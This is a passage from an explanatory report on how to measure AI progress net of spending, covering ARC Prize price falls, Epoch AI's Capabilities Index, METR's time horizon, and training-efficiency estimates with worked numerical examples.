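| Opus 4.8, maximum reasoning (2026) | 92.5% | $2.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum reasoning (July 2026) | 89.0% | $0.02 |

Over those 19 months, the price of scoring 75.7% fell at least 1,300-fold and the price of scoring 87.5% fell 228,000-fold. On a budget of $26 a puzzle, the best score rose from 75.7% to at least 92.5%. All three figures come from the same two curves. The price of scoring 87.5% fell much more because the o3 preview was on a very flat part of its curve, where spending far more added few points.

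The 228,000-fold figure far overstates what a buyer would have saved. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so anyone who needed the puzzles solved in 2024 would have hired a person. For that buyer, the price fell from about $5 to $0.02, or about 250-fold.

### Scores that had no earlier price

A new product has no price for last year, which economists call the new-goods problem. Griliches saw this difficulty with larger computers, and the buyer with a $5 alternative is another example. In 1940 the British economist John Hicks proposed using the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product for the missing price. In the 1990s the American economist Jerry Hausman used supermarket sales to estimate such a price for a new variety of breakfast cereal. The method extends a demand curve to prices that no customer has faced, so the result depends heavily on the assumed shape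 of the curve.

For AI, the missing price could be what it would have cost to get the same score from an older system, which researchers can sometimes measure by running that system with a larger budget. It could also be Hicks's price, which depends on what the result was worth and what else the customer could have done. When the older system's cost is far above Hicks's price, as with the larger o3 run, a price series that starts from that cost greatly exaggerates the benefit to customers.

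If the old system's curve levels off below the new score, the old system can't reach that score at any cost. The slope k is then zero, and dividing by it gives an infinite price fall. The fixed-budget score still works, because it needs only the old system's score at the chosen budget.

ARC Prize wrote of the o3 preview that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". That is plausible, but GPT-4 wasn't the only alternative. According to the same article, a large combination of cheap contest entries could score 81% on a different private set of ARC puzzles. Other systems may therefore have been able to match the o3 preview's 75.7%, though probably not its 87.5%.

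ARC-AGI-3 gives a cleaner example. It puts the model into small games without explaining the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 later reached about 1.5% for roughly $10,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test in September 2026, for $26,000. There is no evidence that spending 2.6 times as much would have brought Opus 4.8 anywhere near that score. This was a capability gain, and it can't be expressed as a fall in price.

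Even so, the comparison covers only the setups ARC Prize tried. In the standard test, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9% for $19,000. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% in the standard test and 97.5% with the extra software. Earlier models might also have done better with different software, so a low score in one setup doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability.

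Astra's results also break the assumption that a higher score costs more. These are some of its scores in the standard test:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

The maximum setting scored highest and cost least, presumably because a model that reasons longer about each move wastes fewer moves. On such a task, long reasoning is a misleading sign of higher spending, because a customer would choose the maximum setting on any budget.

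### A contest with a fixed budget

ARC Prize also runs contests that limit computing, so their results approximate scores at a fixed budget. *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a limit of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each. In the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, the best entry scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, the winner scored 91.25%.

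Customers outside the contest could spend more. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 a puzzle, while a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 a puzzle. By the end of July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash had scored 61.4% at $0.04 a puzzle. The price of scoring 37.6% had fallen at least 55-fold and the price of scoring 54% at least 750-fold, for the same reason as with the o3 preview.

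A fixed budget doesn't isolate improvements in the model, because cheaper serving also raises the score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, using four modest NVIDIA chips for twelve hours. The open-weight model behind it has 176 billion weights. To run it on those chips with many agents at once, Frieder removed parts of the model, stored other parts in three-bit numbers and trained a draft model to speed up decoding. In a normal product, these changes would lower the cost of serving the model. With the hardware and time fixed, they let the agents do more work on each puzzle. The contest is also a narrow test, since entrants build their systems only for these puzzles.

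### Whether the cost of reasoning lasts

Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) measures the role of longer answers more directly, by comparing a reasoning model with its likely predecessor. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, on the assumption that the first grew out of the second. He estimated how much the newer model would gain with answers of the same length as the old model's, and attributed the rest to longer reasoning:

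| | Gain with answers of the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's study and the MIT regressions find similar gains from spending more per answer, although the share for AIME is 92% in Ord's study and 15% in the regressions. Ord's rule of thumb is that 100 times as much inference often raises a model's score from 20% to 80%. That is 1.4 logits for each tenfold increase, close to the 1.5 in the regression for AIME. The shares differ because Ord counts tokens in a single step from one model to the next, whereas Gundlach and his co-authors count dollars over a year and a half. If a new model uses ten times the tokens at a tenth of the price per token, Ord would attribute the gain to longer answers,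 and Gundlach and his co-authors would count it as progress at a fixed cost.

A straight line between score and log spending also doesn't show that the model uses the extra time well. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* makes this point about OpenAI's o1, whose published curve is hard to tell apart from one produced by brute force. Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, and a checker can recognize a correct answer. The chance of getting at least one correct answer is 18% with ten attempts and 87% with 100, even though the model hasn't become better at reasoning.

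Ord's main concern in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* is the cost of longer answers, which a company pays every time someone uses the model, while it pays for training only once. Early reinforcement learning added perhaps 1% to the cost of training, but the long answers it made possible could cost 30 times as much to produce. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computing to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference. Companies could afford large increases only because they had used almost no computing for reinforcement learning before. Once it uses as much computing as the rest of training, increasing it another tenfold multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord therefore expects most further gains from reasoning models to require ever longer answers.

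Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost of an ability doesn't stay high. His main example was FrontierMath, where the cost of scoring 27% fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Denain agreed that reinforcement learning works largely by making long answers useful. But developers can later train smaller models to imitate the long reasoning, or train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. If an ability first costs $50,000 per use and the price falls tenfold a year, it costs $500 two years later.

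Ord's own charts support this reply. OpenAI's o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, and GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3. Ord uses these figures to show how little a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning achieved. But they also mean that a customer who wants a fixed score needs about two-thirds fewer tokens with each new model, and GPT-5 came out less than four months after o3.

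Denain also doubted the 10,000-fold estimate, since it relies on a few points from company charts and better training methods can change the slope. He had reservations about his own side too, because there may be a size below which a model can't do complex work however well its developer trains it. Small models that imitate large ones also tend to be brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the cost of real work may fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

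If a new ability needs answers 30 times as long, the cost per answer returns to its old level in about two years if prices fall fivefold a year, or in a year and a half if they fall tenfold. By then the best models may be using still longer answers for other abilities. A customer with a fixed task therefore pays the higher cost only temporarily, while one who always wants the newest ability keeps paying it.

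Two model releases in late 2026 show a benchmark score rising along with cost, and then the cost of that score falling. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on a combined index of benchmarks and cost about 60% more per task. Ten weeks later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra at about 15% of the cost.

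A rising cost per task may also mean that the tasks have become larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the cost of an AI system should be compared with what a person would charge for the same work. Suppose a person charges $50 an hour. If last year's model did one-hour jobs for $5 and this year's does ten-hour jobs for $50, the cost per task has risen tenfold, but AI still costs a tenth as much as the person. By this standard, progress would count as the result of higher inference spending only if that fraction rose. The article says most progress in 2025 probably did not depend on such a rise, though its charts use invented data.

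The argument applies to agents that take on longer and longer jobs, but not to the GPQA Diamond results. The exam's questions stayed the same, and so did the time a person would need for them, so a higher cost per question is a higher cost relative to human work. For agents, a reader of the Redwood article proposed checking whether the cost of running them doubles faster than the length of the jobs they can finish.

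## Two capability scales: the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon

Epoch AI notes that most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years before the best models approach full marks. Two scales can measure progress over longer periods. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. The time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, is the length of the tasks a model can finish, measured by how long people take to do them.

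Neither scale measures price or speed, so a model that becomes cheaper or faster without otherwise changing keeps its score. But neither scale tightly limits spending, so both can rise because developers let their models work longer on each problem.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The ECI uses the same formula as Zhu's capability scale. The logit of a model's expected score on a benchmark is the benchmark's slope times the difference between the model's capability (its ECI) and the benchmark's difficulty. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

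This differs from a simple average because a score counts for more on a harder test. Suppose model A scores 88% on an old benchmark with a difficulty of 125, and model B scores 50% on a new one with a difficulty of 155. A has the higher average, but if both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, A's capability is 145 and B's is 155.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula then determines the distances between all other models, and *General capability* criticizes this dependence on modelling assumptions. The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. One of those benchmarks is METR's time horizon, so the two scales aren't fully independent. According to Epoch AI, when the ECI was new, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

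### The Bayesian revision

On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index. It used to find the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores, then refit the formula to 500 resampled versions of the data to see how much the results varied. The new Bayesian method calculates a range of plausible values for all these quantities together. A model's published ECI is the average of its range, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

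Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the revision gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and lets researchers compare two models directly. Suppose one model's interval is 158 to 164 and another's is 160 to 166. The overlap suggests that either could be ahead. But if both took the same tests, an error in a test's estimated difficulty moves both models' estimates in the same direction. Researchers can now count how often the second model is ahead across all the plausible sets of values, which may be 95% of the time.

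The new method uses a probability distribution that can't produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters perfect scores as 99.9%. Entering them as 99% would be just as defensible but would change the results. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model expected to score 99.9% is 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one expected to score 99% is 22 points above it. A model's other scores reduce the effect on its ECI. The choice probably matters most for the best models, since they have the most perfect scores. Tim H (2026) raised the problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, two weeks after the revision.

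None of this changed how the index deals with spending.

### The best result at any setting

Many models have several reasoning settings. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* states that the index uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across all of these settings, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. A model's ECI can therefore combine a maximum-effort result on one benchmark with a medium-effort result on another, regardless of what either result cost.

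Choosing the highest score also favors lucky results. If a model has five equally good settings, and chance moves each score by about 2 percentage points, the best of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A model with only one setting doesn't have its score inflated this way. Since newer models tend to have more settings, this slightly exaggerates progress.

The rule applies only to versions with the same name and release date. OpenAI's Pro models, which spend more on each answer, have their own entries. They provide some evidence of what extra spending adds to the index, as do two Chinese model families with reasoning and non-reasoning versions. The scores come from data that Epoch AI collected in September 2026, before the Bayesian revision:

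| Versions compared | ECI, less reasoning | ECI, more reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking (July 2025) | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

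The first two differences are larger because each is between a model that reasons at length and one that mostly doesn't. They also include the effect of extra training, so they don't come from higher spending alone. The standard GPT models already reason, and the Pro versions only reason more. Most of the Pro differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

### The acceleration of 2024

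Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. It also reported that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. In the September 2026 data, the best reasoning models gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models before them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight growth curves by how well each predicted the scores of models released later. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The curves also can't show which change in how models were built and run caused the acceleration, because models began to produce reasoning tokens, developers used much more reinforcement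 learning, and spending per answer rose, all within a few months of each other.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and these limits on resources may have prevented an acceleration. The evidence for this is suggestive but weak, because a model can still reason at length within each attempt, developers haven't focused their training on tasks like these, and there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

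The timing is also a problem for the idea that longer reasoning fully explains the faster METR trend. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, places the start of that trend in February or March 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, that September, and according to the post, several non-reasoning models were already on the faster trend. But Epoch AI estimated that the same measure sped up in October, so the date of the change is uncertain.

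Nobody has published the ECI at a fixed budget, but rough estimates are possible. OpenAI's Pro versions set five of the 13 records by reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026. Without them, three standard versions set records, and a straight line through the records rises 13.2 points a year instead of 14.2. The most expensive versions contributed little to the trend. The one-point difference is a minimum estimate of the effect of spending, because the standard models could still use their highest settings.

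The MIT regressions suggest a wider range. They associated between 15% and 48% of the yearly gain on three benchmarks with higher spending. If the same shares applied to the ECI's 14 points a year, between 7 and 12 points would remain at a fixed cost. Compared with the earlier 6 points a year, the acceleration would almost disappear at the low end and mostly remain at the high end. The earlier figure would also be lower at a fixed cost, since models were getting larger and more expensive to run before 2024. A fixed budget would probably reduce the acceleration, but these data are not enough to determine whether it would eliminate it.

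In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Extending the September trend line to the week of the record gives about 168, though that line used scores from the old method. Three weeks before the record, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

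A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra first took the lead, it scored 170 on a mathematics version of the index but only 164 on a software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. High scores don't mean that a model can do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

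### METR's time horizon

METR measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the study that introduced the time horizon, researchers paid people to do a set of tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. METR then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its results:

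logit(chance of success) = β × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)

Here β is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When the task length equals the horizon, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, it will succeed on about 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability, which METR also reports, is about 24 minutes.

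A model with a two-hour horizon may work for ten minutes or all day, because the horizon doesn't measure the model's own working time. In the original study the models had no time limit, so a faster model had no advantage. Their token limit was generous, and they failed only by submitting wrong answers.

Repeated attempts could raise the time horizon considerably. Suppose the model in the example gets four independent attempts at each task, with a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer. To succeed half the time overall, it needs only a 16% chance of success on each attempt. By the formula, it has that chance on tasks of nearly 14 hours, so the same model's horizon rises almost sevenfold. The real gain would be smaller, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, and most work has no perfect checker.

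METR has also tested the effect of the token budget. It ran each model once with a large budget, then counted any run that had not finished within a smaller budget as a failure. In later calculations from METR's data, GPT-5's horizon was about 30 seconds with the tightest spending limit, about two hours with a limit of $10 per task, and about three and a half hours with no limit. The increase from two hours to three and a half equals three to four months of progress at the recent pace. Extra tokens helped much less when METR ran models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software.

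### When the tasks run out

The time horizon has grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and roughly 17 hours in April 2026. The last figure comes from Globaia, which adds that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

Long horizons are uncertain because METR has few tasks that the newest models fail. If a model succeeds on nearly all tasks up to eight hours and the set contains only a handful of longer ones, the point where success falls to 50% depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR also stopped its human testers after eight hours in the original study, so it could not time longer tasks directly.

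Changes in method have had large effects on these estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a revised set of tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 and so raised estimated yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. Correcting it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about six weeks of progress, but changed those of earlier models less.

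The growth rate also depends on the starting date. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that horizons have recently grown tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

Another weakness is the reliance on human completion times. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead defines the horizon as the task length at which the model's success rate equals that of METR's testers. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with the testers, which produced the absurd number in the title. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same measure would give 35.9 minutes. METR's own definition is more stable because it doesn't depend on how often people fail, but it still needs accurate human times.

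### Whether agents are getting more expensive by the hour

If models finish longer tasks only by spending much more, the time horizon overstates how much useful work they can do. Toby Ord used METR's budget results to estimate what an hour of AI work costs. For each model, Ord found the budget beyond which more spending hardly raised the horizon, and divided that budget by the horizon. A model that needs $16 per task to reach a two-hour horizon would thus cost $8 an hour. The hourly cost was higher for some of the newest models, which Ord considered moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

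In 2026 another analyst used METR's data to study individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model's successful runs on tasks close to its time horizon, the analyst divided the token cost by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. Models typically finished these tasks for about 3% of the human cost, and this percentage did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

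GPT-5 shows why the methods disagree. It needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon between one and two hours, but its typical successful run on tasks of that length cost only $1.29. METR's curve uses tasks of all lengths, including successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. The budget needed to reproduce the published horizon must therefore cover expensive runs on long tasks, but Ord divided it by the length of a shorter task. The analyst calculated that Ord's method gives hourly costs between 9 and 64 times the typical cost of a successful run near the horizon. Because this error varies so much between models, it can easily create a false trend or hide a real one.

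The samples also differed. Ord used fewer and older models, and the rise depended mainly on o3 and GPT-5. METR had no cost data for these two and substituted figures from o1, a particularly expensive model. The later analysis covered more models but estimated their costs from total token counts, assuming that about half of the tokens were output. This assumption fit the data reasonably well for the few tasks where METR had recorded exact costs.

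The 3% figure underestimates the cost of finished work because it leaves out failed runs. At the horizon, a model fails on average once for every success. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, each finished task costs 6% of the human price. If a failed run costs ten times as much, the figure is 33%. Failed runs were indeed expensive for early reasoning models such as o1 and o3. Including them raised the cost for those models but still produced no upward trend, so the absence of an upward trend is better supported than the 3% figure.

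The analyst also recalculated the horizons with a cost limit, counting a run as a success only if the answer was correct and the tokens cost less than a set share of human pay. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and three-quarters of those successes are within the limit. The success rate is then 60%, and the horizon is still longer than an hour. From 2024 onwards, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was 1/4 of human pay, 1/32 of it, or there was no limit.

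This is good evidence that recent growth in horizons did not come from spending more on AI relative to the cost of human labor. However, the results start in 2024, so they can't show whether the acceleration depended on spending. The spending limit also rises with the length of the task. If a person costs $80 an hour, a limit of 1/32 of the human cost allows $2.50 for a one-hour task and $40 for a 16-hour task. The dollar cost of a task at the horizon has therefore risen along with the horizon, even though AI labor has not become more expensive relative to human labor.

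A buyer who wants to know whether AI can do a job more cheaply than a person should use the cost of individual runs, including failed ones. Ord's calculation instead gives the budget needed to reproduce METR's published score.

### Publishing scores at several budgets

Both scales would be easier to interpret if their publishers reported each model's results at several budgets and time limits, as well as the current result with few or no limits.

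For the ECI, Epoch AI could record the cost of every benchmark run and estimate a model's capability separately for each budget, using only the scores it reached within that budget. The benchmarks' difficulties and slopes should stay the same at every budget to put all the results on one scale. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes almost the same procedure for subjects such as mathematics, where the difficulties and slopes come from the main index and the models' capabilities are re-estimated from the scores in one subject.

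An invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 shows what this would add:

| | Score at $1 per question | Score at $10 per question | ECI at $1 | ECI at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 62% | 150 | 155 |
| New model | 62% | 73% | 155 | 160 |

If the developer of the old model offered only the $1 setting, the current index would show a gain of 10 points, from 150 to 160. With the budget fixed at either $1 or $10, the gain is 5 points. The other 5 points came from spending ten times as much, which would also have improved the old model.

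Epoch AI could start with the 13 benchmark entries it runs itself, because it takes the scores for 14 older benchmarks from developers' own reports, which may not include costs. The budgets should also differ between benchmarks, because $1 is a lot for a multiple-choice question and very little for a day of programming. Epoch could set each benchmark's budgets at 1, 10 and 100 times the cost of running a chosen reference model on it.

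For the time horizon, limits based on human pay make more sense, since the tasks keep getting longer. METR could publish horizons at 1%, 10% and 100% of what a human would be paid for the task, and at one or two fixed dollar budgets. It could estimate most of these from existing runs by counting those that went over the limit as failures. But a model told that its budget is small may work differently, for example by giving up on a slow approach earlier, so METR would need to rerun some tasks with the limit stated in advance.

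Time limits would show the benefit of speed. Suppose an agent produces 300,000 tokens one after another to finish a task that takes a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, it takes 100 minutes, and at 100 tokens a second, it takes 50 minutes. With no time limit, both versions get the same score. If the limit is the time a person would need, only the faster version succeeds. A horizon with this limit would rise when better chips run the same weights faster, so METR should report it separately from the horizon without a time limit.

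As in ARC Prize's contests, scores on a fixed budget can rise because serving gets cheaper as well as because models get better. To separate the two effects, evaluators should publish the number of input, output and cached tokens in each run, and the time it took. Anyone could then recalculate the old model's results at today's prices. Any resulting rise in its score at $1 would be due to lower prices rather than a capability gain.

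Artificial Analysis already reports the cost of running its index on each model, so customers could see that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol but cost more to run. Finding out how well Astra would have done on Sol's budget requires a second run of Astra at a lower setting.

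## Training efficiency and effective compute

Neither the ECI nor METR's time horizon accounts for how much compute was used to train a model. Researchers measure training efficiency by estimating how much training compute, in arithmetic operations, is needed to reach a given capability, and how that amount changes over time. This is the training equivalent of the fixed-score price, which measures inference in dollars.

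A model's effective compute is the training compute that an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 units of compute, using a method three times as efficient as the old one. The old method would have needed 30 units, so the model's effective compute is 30. If the developer's previous model used 5 units and the old method, effective compute has risen sixfold, a factor of two from extra compute times a factor of three from the better method.

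Effective compute values a model's quality by what it would have cost to produce with base-period methods. Denison wanted to use the same criterion for computers, but he applied it to the machine, while effective compute applies it to what the model can do. It doesn't measure what that quality is worth to users, so a model with 30 units is not necessarily three times as useful as one with 10. It also leaves out the cost of running the model. A developer may train a small model for much longer than usual because it will be cheap to run, and this makes the training look inefficient.

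### Estimates of the yearly gain

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that better methods for recognizing images doubled effective compute about every nine months. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found a doubling time of 8.4 months, or a 2.7-fold gain a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so a regression has trouble separating the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by using families of models that a developer had trained in several sizes with the same methods and data. Within a family, differences in capability should come from compute alone. The paper introduced the method behind the ECI, with different units, so that GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Its equation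 for training is:

capability = k × log compute + b

Here k is the rise in capability per unit of the natural log of compute, and b is the quality of the method. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. As with fixed-score prices, dividing the yearly rise in b by k gives the yearly saving at a fixed capability. This is 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77 in natural logs, so the compute needed falls about sixfold a year.

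The answer depends heavily on k:

| Choice of method | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6-fold |
| k from Llama 2 only (0.20) | 4-fold |
| k from Llama 3.1 only (0.12) | 20-fold |
| Distilled models included | 5-fold |
| k from all models with a compute estimate | 2.7-fold |
| Trend in the most efficient models, not the most capable | 9-fold |

With statistical error included, the three Llama families give a range from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold. Estimating k from all models lowers the result because it attributes part of the benefit of better methods to more compute.

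As a check that didn't use the equation, Ho and his co-authors also looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The gains ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. With this method, a difference between companies can easily look like a trend. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month of progress would imply a gain of about 244-million-fold a year.

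The sixfold figure may also include gains from spending more to run a model, because the capability scores use each model's best result at any setting. If a longer-reasoning setting adds 0.3 to a model's score, the equation gives a sixfold gain in training efficiency, equal to a full year's progress, even if the training didn't change.

### Which innovations mattered

According to the 2024 study, language models in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute than those in 2012 to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They trained small language models, changed one part of the method at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well.

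They tested five kinds of change within the transformer, the design behind today's language models:

- activation functions, the formulas that artificial neurons apply to their inputs
- ways of representing word order
- normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range
- schedules for how large the corrections should be at each stage of training
- optimizers, the rules for adjusting the weights

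Most of these changes saved less than half the compute, and the choice of schedule made almost no difference. The researchers also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold gain. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

This is far below 22,000-fold, but the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance, 29-fold at a higher one, and an estimated 77-fold at the compute typical of 2017. The gains from changes within the transformer grew almost not at all with scale.

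The other gain that depended on scale came from dividing compute better between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using extra compute mainly to make models larger. In 2022 other researchers found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The two recommendations differ little for small models, but the difference grows with compute.

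Gundlach and his co-authors estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold by extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the new balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The factor of 352 is much less certain than the small-scale results because it depends on a trend measured on models with at most 29 million weights continuing up to 1.3 × 10²² operations. The researchers also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better.

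The experiments also left out improvements in training data, which may explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold gap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total gain is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. This is well below the sixfold estimate, but the experiment covered only public methods and used a tiny fraction of the compute behind a leading model. Patel and Han also measured performance on fairly easy multiple-choice tests, because the usual measure, how well a model predicts text, depends on the text it was trained on.

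### A base period for scale

If a method's advantage grows with compute, the efficiency gain depends on the scale at which researchers compare the old and new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and better methods in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10 × 10²⁵ operations to match the second model, so the gain is 3.3-fold at the 2026 scale. If the company had instead used the new methods with the 2025 amount of compute, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result, so the gain is 2.5-fold at the 2025 scale.

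This is the base-period problem of index numbers, which gave Griliches different results for cars at 1950 and 1960 prices. In Davidson's example, scale plays the role of prices. A statistician could take the geometric mean of the two gains, 2.9-fold, but the separate figures are both useful. The 3.3-fold gain measures how much compute the new methods saved the company on the model it trained. The 2.5-fold gain measures how much they would have helped if the company had been unable to get more chips.

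The choice of reference method causes a similar problem. Suppose the company trains a third model in 2027, with three times as much compute again but no new methods, and the advantage over the 2025 methods keeps growing at the same rate:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used (10²⁵ operations) | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Methods used | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Compute needed with 2025 methods (10²⁵ operations) | 1 | 10 | 40 |
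| Efficiency relative to 2025 methods | 1 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Efficiency relative to the previous year's methods | – | 3.3 | 1 |

Training efficiency rises by another third in 2027 when measured against the 2025 methods, even though there were no new discoveries, but doesn't change when measured against the previous year's methods. A chained index would use the previous year's methods as its baseline and attribute the rest of the improvement to compute.

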